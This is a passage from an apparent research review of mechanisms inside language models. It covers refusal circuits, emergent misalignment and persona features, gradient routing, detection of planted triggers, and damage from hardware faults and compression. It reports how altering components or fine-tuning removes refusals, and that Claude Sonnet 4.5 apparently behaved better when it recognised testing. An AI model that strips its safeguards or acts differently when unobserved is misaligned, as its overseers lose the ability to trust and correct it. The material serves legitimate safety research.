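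The effect may also not be specific to harmful requests. When Chu and colleagues permanently strengthened several parts of the pathway in six models, five of them refused more harmless requests that sounded risky. Mistral-7B's refusal rate on these requests rose from 31.6% to 48.3%. Chu and colleagues call such changes modest, but the increases suggest that some of the safety gain came from a greater readiness to refuse in general.

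### How many blocks write the refusal direction

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (October 2026), Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues looked for the components that produce the refusal direction, treating each attention or feed-forward block as one component. For each model, they altered what every block before a chosen layer contributed to the direction. They then searched for a smaller set of blocks where the same change would affect the model's responses about as much.

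| Model | Blocks in the smaller set | Share of earlier blocks | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 27 | 48.1% | 88.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 of 29 | 37.9% | 96.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 28.6% | 100.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 28.2% | 90.9% |

Between 28% and 48% of the earlier blocks (counting the token lookup table as one block) are enough to reproduce most of the effect. They may not all be necessary, since the search removes one block at a time and could miss a smaller set. But when Siu and colleagues varied how the search broke ties, a core of 8 to 12 blocks always remained.

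They also altered only the blocks outside each set. This had almost no effect on Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4-mini, which gave harmful answers to 1.6% and 3.3% of requests. Mistral Small 3.2 gave harmful answers to 17.8% and Qwen3-4B to 34.6%, so refusal seems to be more redundant in those two models.

Attribution again did not reliably show which blocks mattered. Two of the selected feed-forward blocks in Qwen3-4B push against the refusal direction on average, so ranking blocks by contribution would have put them last. But leaving either one out would have lowered the set's effect by about 10 percentage points.

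The study also helps explain why altering attention heads had so little effect on Gemma-2-2B's responses. Eight of the 13 blocks selected in that model are feed-forward blocks, which Frank did not alter. This can't be the whole explanation, because nine of the 11 blocks selected in Phi-4-mini are also feed-forward blocks, yet altering ten attention heads in that model changed most of its responses.

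Altering the refusal direction throughout a network can disturb much more than refusal. In Phi-4-mini, altering it in every earlier block lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 22.4 points. Altering a slightly narrower version of the smaller set lowered the score by only 2.0 points.

### Backup features

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) worked at a finer scale, looking for features that refusal depends on in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each harmful prompt, they searched for a small set of features whose suppression changed the response. Across all the prompts, they collected 2,538 different features in Gemma-2-2B and 110 in Llama-3.1-8B. Different prompts can depend on different features, so these totals don't show how many a single refusal needs.

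Many of the features (1,656 in Gemma-2-2B and 77 in Llama-3.1-8B) were inactive when the model refused normally. When Prakash and colleagues left these alone and suppressed only the active ones, the number of changed responses out of 861 prompts fell from about 284 to 103 in Gemma-2-2B and from about 603 to 372 in Llama-3.1-8B. The most likely explanation is self-repair, in which inactive features become active once others are suppressed. This is more direct evidence of backups than finding that a removal does little damage, because it identifies the features that take over.

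### Refusal in Sarvam-30B

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied why Sarvam-30B complies with some harmful requests in one language that it refuses in another. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model for English and Indian languages that reasons at length before answering. Its representation of harm was much the same in all six languages they tested, with cosine similarities of about 0.9 between English and the Indian languages in the middle of the network. The failure therefore seems to occur after the model detects harm.

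The change in the residual stream that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction in every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. This change was largest in the last layers, while the harm signal was strongest in the middle layers. Both results support Zhao and colleagues' distinction between harmfulness and refusal.

Kompella and Mahajan used gradients to trace the refusal signal mainly to the experts in the last layer, which pushed towards refusal with a score of +9.5. Attention in the same layer pushed against refusal with a score of −8.9. To test this, they halved the output of that attention block. The model then refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 1 of 35 harmless ones. Perplexity rose by only 9%, so the model's general output remained largely intact.

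Altering only the few heads that seemed most responsible had no effect. The model refused 0% to 6% of the requests, compared with 3% without any change. Most of these responses ended before the model refused or complied, so the test was weaker than the one on the whole attention block. The result still fits those from Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, where altering small groups of heads often had much less effect than larger interventions.

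Strengthening the harm signal in a single forward pass had no lasting effect on Sarvam-30B's output, but strengthening it at every step while the model wrote its response made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. The decision to refuse therefore seems to form as the model writes. In Qwen3-8B, however, Frank found that the refusal signal was almost the same at the last token of the prompt and the first token of the answer. Sarvam-30B's long reasoning may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this in a second reasoning model.

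Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of the analysis in Qwen3-30B-A3B, without long reasoning. Using direct logit attribution, they found almost no contribution from attention. Using the gradient method, which includes indirect effects, they found an attention block that opposed refusal about as strongly as the experts promoted it. The overall arrangement was similar, but strengthening the experts had only a partial effect before the output became garbled.

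### How concentrated refusal is

The answer depends on what researchers count as a part and what they measure.

| Part | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One head of 1,152 in Qwen3-8B | Likelihood of the control answer | 1.13% of the gap |
| One head of 768 in Phi-4-mini | Human-scored refusals | 1 fewer out of 33 |
| Ten heads of 768 in Phi-4-mini | Human-scored refusals | 25 fewer out of 33 |
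| Detection heads in six models | Activity of refusal heads | 0.7% to 34.6% of the gap |
| 10 to 13 blocks in four models | Responses to harmful requests | 88% to 101% of the full effect |
| One attention block in Sarvam-30B, halved | Responses to harmful requests | Refused 54% of those it had answered |

Refusal looks most concentrated when the part studied is a direction, because a direction collects the output of many components, and much less concentrated when the part is an attention head. The location of the heads also varies between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) identifies the heads that contribute most to a direction shared by refusals of harmful requests and admissions of not knowing something. These heads were in the last fifth of the network in a Llama model and a Qwen model, but between 12% and 60% of the way through a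 Gemma model. Removing the top five heads weakened the shared signal more than removing random heads did, although this was again a measure of the model's internal activity, not its behaviour.

The ten heads in Phi-4-mini are the strongest candidate so far for a gate under the four tests. They make up 1.3% of the model's heads, and altering them eliminated about three-quarters of refusals. But the human-scored experiment didn't test whether they are sufficient or specific, and ten heads spread over several layers are not a single point of failure. Some evidence suggests that L17.H17 is a trigger inside Qwen3-8B, but no experiment has shown that altering it changes whether the model refuses.

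## Training experiments: models built with or without a gate

In an ordinary model, researchers can't check a search method's results against a known answer. Training experiments reduce this problem because researchers know part of the answer when they build a behaviour into a model themselves, as Mueller and colleagues did with the circuit they designed.

How much researchers know about a model depends on what they control in its training. If they let training change only a few weights, they know where the change is but not which later components respond to it. If they train a model to react to a trigger, they know which inputs cause the behaviour but not which components produce it. They know most when they also choose where in the network the learning happens.

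### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, and they called this behaviour emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone doesn't explain it.

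Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, sets out two possible explanations for why narrow training changes behaviour on other topics. The training may shift a gate that many topics share, or it may slightly change many parts of the model, some of which happen to matter elsewhere. Nadaf also notes that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

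### A rank-one adapter

Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce the effect. They used adapters, which leave a weight matrix W frozen and train a small addition to it. The smallest kind, a rank-one adapter, consists of one vector a, as long as the matrix's input, and one vector b, as long as its output:

W′x = Wx + s (a · x) b

Here s is a fixed scaling factor and a · x is a single number, so the adapter can add only a multiple of b, whatever the input.

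Each down-projection matrix in Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models researchers use for this work, turns 13,824 intermediate values into 5,120 channels. A rank-one adapter on one of these matrices has 13,824 + 5,120 = 18,944 trainable parameters, compared with about 71 million in the matrix itself and more than 14 billion in the whole model.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results of Turner and colleagues, who tested models as small as half a billion parameters and adapters as small as rank one on a single matrix. Models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time.

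The rank-one version is good evidence that a small part can control much larger ones. The direct route from b to the output could only raise or lower the scores of the same list of tokens together, whatever the question. The varied harmful answers must therefore come mostly from later layers that respond to b.

A rank-one adapter has few weights, but it can still make a large change to the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which re-examines whether the phenomenon is robust, sets the adapter's scaling factor to 256, as earlier work did. Turner and colleagues also restricted the whole change to one place in the model. Their result shows that changing one place is enough to produce the phenomenon. It doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would concentrate the change there.

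### The same direction in different fine-tunes

Soligo, Turner and colleagues then found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice represent misalignment in similar ways. They took a direction from one misaligned model's activations and ablated it in others, which removed most of their misalignment.

Nadaf found a similar overlap in three models that Turner's team had published, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The models' shared directions scored 0.90 for similarity, compared with 0.11 for a control.

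In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) changed the learning schedule to try to teach a model a narrow lesson without making it misaligned on other topics. They found no convincing run in which the model fitted the training data equally well and was better aligned on those topics. They could also use the original model's activations on a question to partly predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it, which suggests that fine-tuning uses something the model already has.

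### Persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and separately on insecure code. Every dataset produced broad misalignment, while correct answers in the same subjects did not.

They then broke the activations in the model's middle layer into 2.1 million features. To find the relevant ones, they:

1. recorded how strongly each feature responded to 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning;
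2. kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most;
3. added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

The strongest of the ten features, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

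By the tests used here, this feature is small, largely sufficient and seems to be at least partly necessary. The evidence for necessity is weaker than an ablation would provide, because subtracting a direction can push activity below its normal level instead of only removing the increase. Other features also affect the harmful behaviour. Adding this one made the model recommend more illegal acts but not give more false answers, while a feature for sarcasm did increase false answers. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of harmful behaviours, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures exactly.

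The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code again, this time on secure code, for 35 steps with four examples each. Only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice may therefore have suppressed the general misalignment without undoing what the model had learned from the insecure code.

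The toxic persona feature was also useful as a warning. When only 5% of the training examples were wrong, the feature was already more active, but the model scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were wrong. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which also scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

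In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis in four open-weight models. Steering individual features raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62%, and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates. The researchers then searched a million web pages from a pre-training corpus for text related to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. These stories are a plausible source of the features, but showing that they are the cause would require training a model without them.

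### Blocking the persona directions during training

Nadaf went further by removing a group of directions during training. To find them in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, he passed the same text through the model twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activations therefore reflected the description of the speaker. He repeated this in four unrelated subjects, and the resulting directions overlapped heavily.

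When Nadaf removed these directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% without the removal. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. When he added the directions to the original model, the rate rose with the strength of the addition, up to 45.4%.

He concludes that the directions are necessary and sufficient for broad misalignment. However, removing them also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. A model that learned nothing from the bad advice would also score 0%, so the intervention may have prevented the model from learning the advice, and the random control doesn't rule this out. Adding the directions avoids this problem but shows only that they are sufficient.

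Editing the weights after fine-tuning was much less effective. The tendency survived all three methods Nadaf tried. After the most precise edit, misalignment reappeared at the same strength of stimulation as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the signal had re-formed within the directions he had cleared. So cutting the directions a behaviour uses out of the weights may not remove the behaviour, even when those directions are known.

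His experiments also failed to reproduce the control that originally defined emergent misalignment. Models he trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the version framed as educational, which is the opposite of what Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o. These results suggest that the effect of framing depends on the model, but the rates are low and come from one 14-billion-parameter model, so they don't overturn the original result.

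### Confining a capability to a chosen part

In all these studies, the researchers had to find where the behaviour ended up. Gradient routing lets them choose the location in advance. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method, which changes only how a network learns. If a is a component's activation and m is a mask with a value of 0 or 1, they replace a with:

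m a + (1 − m) stop(a)

The function "stop" leaves the value of a unchanged but prevents training from sending a gradient back through it. The formula therefore gives a for either value of m, so the mask does not affect the network's output. But when m is 0, the network learns nothing from that example through that component. Researchers choose a different mask for each kind of data to control which parts of the network learn from which examples.

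Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the second half. To check whether information about 0 to 4 had leaked into the second half, they trained a separate network to redraw every digit from that half alone. It drew 5 to 9 well, but produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. This is a stricter test than deleting the first half, because it can detect leaked information that the original network doesn't use.

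In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed what the model learned from the word "California" to a single channel of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Adding one number to that channel then made the model write about California. The channel also became associated with Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those words. They call this absorption, and its disadvantage is that the planted control is less specific than they intended.

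Absorption is useful for removing a capability because nobody can label every relevant document. Suppose a developer wants a model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject but has labelled only half of the texts about it. If the developer deletes the labelled half, the whole network still learns from the other half. With gradient routing, the labelled half is used to train a designated part of the network. The model may then also use that part when it learns from the unlabelled half, in which case removing the part also removes much of what the model learned from those texts.

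Cloud and colleagues tested this on children's stories, aiming to make a model forget those that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They added neurons to a 28-million-parameter model and trained it while routing selected words from the forest stories to those neurons. They then deleted the neurons and briefly retrained the model on the other stories. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed the capability better than every other method they tested, including deleting the labelled stories before training. They also applied the method to a 700-million-parameter model.

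*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a successor called selective gradient masking. The researchers used it to remove one of two languages from a model trained on synthetic data, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. In both cases, it gave a better trade-off between forgetting the target and keeping everything else than filtering did. It also resisted further training meant to restore the lost knowledge, which easily reverses many methods applied to a finished model. Its main disadvantage is that training takes more computation.

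In the synthetic experiment, the researchers also measured how much the rest of the network learned from unlabelled text in the language they wanted to remove, and found this leakage to be minimal. Leakage is harder to measure in a real corpus, where nobody has a complete list of the passages that teach biology.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable modules, so that one training run can produce versions of a model with different capabilities. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the capabilities were better isolated in larger models. Removing a module worked about as well as training on filtered data, and far better when only some of the data had labels. Filtered data is an imperfect standard, though, because a model can sometimes work out a missing fact from related ones it has seen.

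### Detecting a planted trigger

A model with a planted trigger behaves normally until its input contains a particular cue. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether they could tell from such a model's activations that it was about to misbehave. They recorded the activations when the model answered "yes" and when it answered "no" to a general question about whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference as a direction. They did not need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour to do this.

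A randomly chosen prompt that would cause the bad behaviour scored higher along this direction than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time. But the direction could be a result of whatever triggers the behaviour, rather than the trigger itself, and the study didn't identify which components write to it. MacDiarmid and colleagues also cautioned that the signal might be so clear because of the artificial way the models had acquired the behaviour.

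### Training without massive activations or sinks

Researchers can also try to train a model that doesn't come to depend on a small component. They have made the most progress with massive activations and attention sinks, which they can reduce by changing the architecture.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output Y of each attention head by a learned value between 0 and 1:

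Y′ = Y × σ(XW)

X is the normalised residual stream at the current token, W is a small matrix of new weights, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The multiplier, which Qiu and colleagues call a gate, controls how much of a head's output passes through. When a head has nothing useful to contribute, the gate can reduce its output almost to zero, so the head no longer needs to attend to the first token by default. Each head has its own gate, so the design doesn't create one central switch.

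In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, adding a gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. The gate added 201 million weights, whereas adding 400 million weights as extra experts lowered perplexity only to 5.96. A simpler gate, with one multiplier per head, added only 1.6 million weights and lowered perplexity to 5.79. Gating also reduced the average share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) report in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that the average largest activation in the same experiments fell from about 1,053 to 94.

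Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together, but several experiments have separated them. Rizwan and colleagues report that when Qiu's team made all heads share the same multipliers, the massive activations shrank but the first token still received 30.1% of attention. Sun and colleagues tested this more systematically by training versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are.

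| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each channel | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learned multiplier for each channel, dependent on the current input | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Learned multiplier for each channel, fixed after training | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
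| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The bounded function nearly eliminated massive activations but led to more sinks. Training only on later positions reduced sinks but made massive activations ten times as large. The input-dependent multiplier suppressed both. Perplexity hardly changed in any of these versions, so the model doesn't seem to need either phenomenon to predict text well. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also found a strong sink in a model without unusually large activations.

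The multiplier has to depend on the input, as the fifth row shows. It also helps to give different heads or channels different multipliers. When Sun and colleagues used one value for the whole token, the sink ratio was still 31.2%. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) offer an explanation in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*. In a model with about a billion parameters, the gate reduced patterns associated with the sink to 74% of their relative strength, and patterns with little connection to it only to 94.5%. When they replaced the gate's values with their average for each token, the figures were 95.7% and 99.0%. The gate therefore seems to work by weakening some patterns more than others, and a single value per token does this much less well.

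In models with about a million parameters, Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of gating on sinks. They also removed almost all of a sink by changing only what the model learned to predict. Their models are thousands of times smaller than those of Qiu and colleagues, so these results are weak evidence about large models, but they suggest that the architecture isn't the only cause of sinks.

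### How a massive activation grows

In a standard model, chance seems to determine which channel has the largest activation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three copies of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. The three largest channels at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one copy, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. This fits the earlier finding that two published copies of BERT have outliers in different channels. Researchers therefore have to repeat the search for every newly trained model, even if the architecture is familiar.

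The dominant channels emerge early in training. In one copy, the three channels that finished largest were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Other large channels then gradually shrank. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the top three's share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%.

McClendon and colleagues trace the size of massive activations to a balance between two forces. Training pushes the weights that write to a channel to grow, while weight decay, a standard technique, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Let m be the size of the activation and λ the strength of the decay. Until the activation peaks, m is roughly proportional to the size of the weights. If the push outwards weakens as c/m and the pull inwards grows as λm, growth stops when:

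c/m = λm, so m = √(c/λ)

Quadrupling the decay should therefore halve the peak. This matches experiments in which they varied λ in a 51-million-parameter model. They chose the form c/m to fit those peaks, so the match is not independent evidence. But the same form implies that the weights grow with the square root of time before the peak, and they did.

The researchers also restarted training from a point near the peak. The typical size of all activations kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that training their much larger model without weight decay raised its largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275. However, the account doesn't explain why a massive activation shrinks after its peak. In one run, the weights that write to the channel kept growing while the activation fell.

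The leading channels are also redundant with one another. At step 16,000, ablating any one of them in Pythia-410m reduced the share of attention going to the sink by at most 0.015, but ablating three together reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. This measurement came before the top three had reached 99% of the squared length, so it doesn't show how much redundancy remained at the end of training.

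McClendon and colleagues suggest that the sink will re-form on other channels if one is suppressed. They say the comparison between random seeds confirms this, but it shows only that other channels could have taken the role from the start. When they suppressed a massive activation in the small model and continued training, the same channel grew back. They did not test what happens if that channel is permanently unavailable.

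### Whether these models still have super weights

Nobody seems to have tested whether a model trained without massive activations still has super weights, but it might. In Llama-7B, restoring the massive activation after removing the super weight repaired only part of the damage, so the weight must matter for other reasons too.

Outside researchers could run this test now on Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which has public weights and, as Kim and colleagues note, uses the attention gate. The usual search for super weights would not be enough, because it relies on spikes. Researchers would also have to remove weights that rank highly by another measure, such as how sensitive the model's error is to them, and compare the damage with the damage from removing random weights in the same layers.

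### Whether planted gates are easier to find

A gate that researchers plant may be much easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search was relatively straightforward. They knew which behaviour to look for and had questions that reliably produced it. They could also compare the model before and after a short period of training on narrow data, which made the relevant changes stand out. Researchers can't make this comparison for a gate that forms during pre-training, because the only earlier version of the model can do very little.

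The researchers tested how much one of these advantages mattered by ranking features by how much their activity had increased on the training examples instead of the test questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But to confirm that a feature affected behaviour, the researchers had to know what behaviour to measure.

Exact patching did poorly on the circuit designed by Mueller and colleagues, which shows that a planted mechanism isn't always easy to find. Such a failure is a good reason to distrust a method, but success is harder to interpret, especially if the planted gate is a single adapter or the search starts with an earlier copy of the model. A harder test would be for one group to train a gate into a model gradually, among many unrelated tasks, and give another group only the finished model.

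## Deployed models: what is known about the risk

There is very little evidence about deployed models. Almost all the experiments described so far used open-weight models in laboratories. Nobody appears to have traced a public incident to a single component inside a deployed model. Such incidents may be rare, or companies may not look for the component responsible, since they can retrain a misbehaving model or return to an earlier version without finding out which part failed.

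Researchers have measured how models respond to some of the damage that deployment can cause, mainly from hardware faults and compression.

### Random and systematic damage

Llama-7B has one known super weight among about seven billion weights, so a fault that changes one weight at random has about a 1 in 7 billion chance of hitting it, and usually affects only one machine. But if a compression, pruning or editing method mishandles the super weight, it does so every time someone runs it on that model, and everyone who downloads the result gets the same damage.

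The 1 in 7 billion figure understates the danger of random faults, which can also make an unimportant weight enormous. Many models store weights as 16-bit numbers with five exponent bits. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a typical small weight multiplies it by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One in 16 random flips hits this bit.

People can also damage a model deliberately, and choosing which bits to change takes far fewer changes than random faults would.

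### Hardware faults while a model is running

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit per trial in three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters. The bit was either in a stored weight or in the result of a calculation. On 13 tests, the largest average loss of accuracy across the three models was 4.2 percentage points for multiple-choice questions and 5.0 points for generated answers. A few exponent bits accounted for most of the serious damage.

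Faults in the calculations did the most harm in the last three or four layers, where few layers remain to dampen the error. Within the last layer, the down-projection was the most vulnerable part, and faults there lowered accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions by 7 to 10 points. Super weights are also in down-projections, but usually in early layers, so random errors do not necessarily do the most harm where the most important weights are.

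Compressed models, by contrast, can tolerate many random bit flips. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) stored the weights of OPT-125M, a small Meta model from 2022, as 8-bit integers and gave each bit a 0.03% chance of flipping. The affected layers contain about 85 million weights, so roughly 200,000 bits flipped in each trial. Perplexity stayed near normal in most of the 500 trials. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a flip can't make a weight much larger than the largest weights that share its scale.

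Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst one. Liu and Chen replayed some of these trials one fault at a time and found single bits that could cause the collapse alone, which they call single points of failure. If every collapse had such a cause, about 180 critical bits out of 680 million would explain the failure rate, and a random bit flip would have about a 1 in 4 million chance of hitting one.

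All the traced critical bits were in weights that multiply the same input channel. Its value reached about 6, while nearby channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A layer multiplies each weight by its input, so the same change to a weight changed the layer's output about 30 times as much in this channel as in an ordinary one. The weights were dangerous because their input was an outlier, even if they weren't important themselves.

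### Hardware faults during training

Hardware can also miscalculate without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to Meta (2025), it is often caused by defects in the silicon and can go unnoticed for long periods. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists Google, Meta, ByteDance and DeepSeek among the companies that have raised the problem.

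*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. There seems to be no comparable public figure for models already serving users.

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks, and trained the same models on them and on healthy machines. The errors in one step's gradient were at most 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient. During pre-training, the weights of the models on the faulty machines drifted away from those of the models on healthy machines, but both sets of models had almost the same error on the training data.

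Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on question sets gave similar accuracy on most of the faulty machines to that on the healthy one. Using one of these faulty machines changed the model's answers no more than reordering the training data did. But on one question set, the model trained on a faulty machine scored 0%, compared with 90.8% for the model trained on the healthy machine. The failed model's training error had jumped near the end of the run. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier in training, and their models recovered.

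A fault that causes a small jump in error during training can also do more lasting harm than one that causes a large jump. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults while training two models with about 130 million parameters. Faults in the feed-forward blocks caused large jumps in error that later training mostly corrected. Faults in the queries and keys, which determine where attention heads look, caused only modest jumps but left the largest differences at the end of training. A monitor that checks only for jumps in error would tend to miss these query and key faults.

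### Damage from compression

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, usually by rounding each to the nearest of a fixed set of levels. A large outlier can make this rounding much less accurate for the other values. Suppose most values lie between −1 and 1 but one is 1,000. An 8-bit format has 256 levels, and spacing them evenly from −1 to 1,000 puts them about 3.9 apart. The outlier is preserved, but nearly all the other values round to the same level, so the differences between them are lost.

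Yu and colleagues tested a simple remedy in which they set aside the largest activation, rounded everything else, and then restored that activation at its original precision. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2.

| Model | 16-bit | Plain 8-bit | 8-bit, largest activation preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 |
| Llama-30B | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 5.58 | 5.57 |
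| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 |
| OLMo-1B | 10.12 | 10.79 | 10.23 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 |

Plain rounding raised perplexity by 1% to 16%, far less than the 214-fold increase from removing Llama-7B's super weight. Preserving one activation undid about three-quarters of the damage in OLMo-7B, but very little of it in Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B.

Yu and colleagues also rounded weights to 4 bits, in blocks that share a scale. Larger blocks save more memory but reduce accuracy more. Llama-7B's average accuracy was 70.1% originally, 69.6% with blocks of 8 by 8 weights and 66.2% with blocks of 64 by 64. Accuracy fell less as blocks grew when they clipped the extreme weights before rounding and then restored the super weight. But they didn't test clipping without restoring the super weight, which would have shown how much harm a careless compression method could do.

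Common compression tools may already avoid the worst outcome. Yu and colleagues examined two, AWQ and SqueezeLLM, both designed to protect important weights in general. In Llama-7B, AWQ scales the super weight up 12 times before rounding, and SqueezeLLM keeps it at 16-bit precision.

Pruning can do much more damage. Mixture-of-experts models use a lot of memory, so engineers sometimes remove the experts that the router selects least often. Aleksandrov and colleagues did this to their comment-labelling versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which use learned vectors in the prompt or in every layer. The scores below range from 0 to 1, and a model that gives no labels scores 0.330.

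| Version | Intact | Least-used half removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.466 | 0.575 |
| 100 vectors in the prompt | 0.833 | 0.814 |
| 200 vectors in the prompt | 0.816 | 0.330 |
| 500 vectors in the prompt | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| 500 vectors in every layer | 0.805 | 0.330 |

Two pruned versions of the model stopped giving readable answers. In both, pruning had removed all three of the model's super experts, which the router doesn't select especially often. When Aleksandrov and colleagues removed the same number of experts but kept those three, the scores recovered to 0.803 and 0.768.

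This is the clearest evidence that an ordinary engineering procedure can destroy a model by removing a few particular parts. The failure is also hard to predict, since the same procedure improved the original model's score and hardly affected two of the adapted versions.

### Inherited weak points

Many products are fine-tuned versions of a few open-weight models. In the models researchers have checked, super weights stay in the same positions after instruction tuning, so a compression tool that mishandles one could damage all the products built on the same model.

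However, a product doesn't always depend on the same parts as its base model. Adding 500 learned vectors to every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, without changing the model's own weights, reduced one super expert's largest output from 458 to 0.55. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also seems less fragile, since removing its two super experts lowered the scores of adapted versions by about 0.06 at most. Its attention heads can attend to nothing, which may explain why it depends less on massive activations.

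There is much less evidence about whether behavioural gates survive fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have tracked a confirmed gate from a base model into the models fine-tuned from it, partly because few gates have been confirmed. Fine-tuning can weaken the behaviour itself. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning chat models on harmless data could unintentionally make them refuse fewer dangerous requests.

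In 2024, Boyi Wei and colleagues identified about 3% of a model's weights as critical to safety and tested whether freezing them would preserve the model's refusals. Fine-tuning could still undo the refusals. Because fine-tuning can defeat the original mechanism without altering it, a company that checks only whether the component known to control refusals is intact could miss the change.

### Inspecting closed models

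Outside researchers can send prompts to a closed model and read its answers, but they can't record or replace its activations. Only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can run the experiments needed to find a gate.

Developers have published a few such experiments, including OpenAI's study of persona features in GPT-4o. Another is in Anthropic's September 2025 system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model often recognised that it was probably being tested, and may have behaved well for that reason. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations associated with this recognition and repeated some of the tests, harmful behaviour became more common in some of them.

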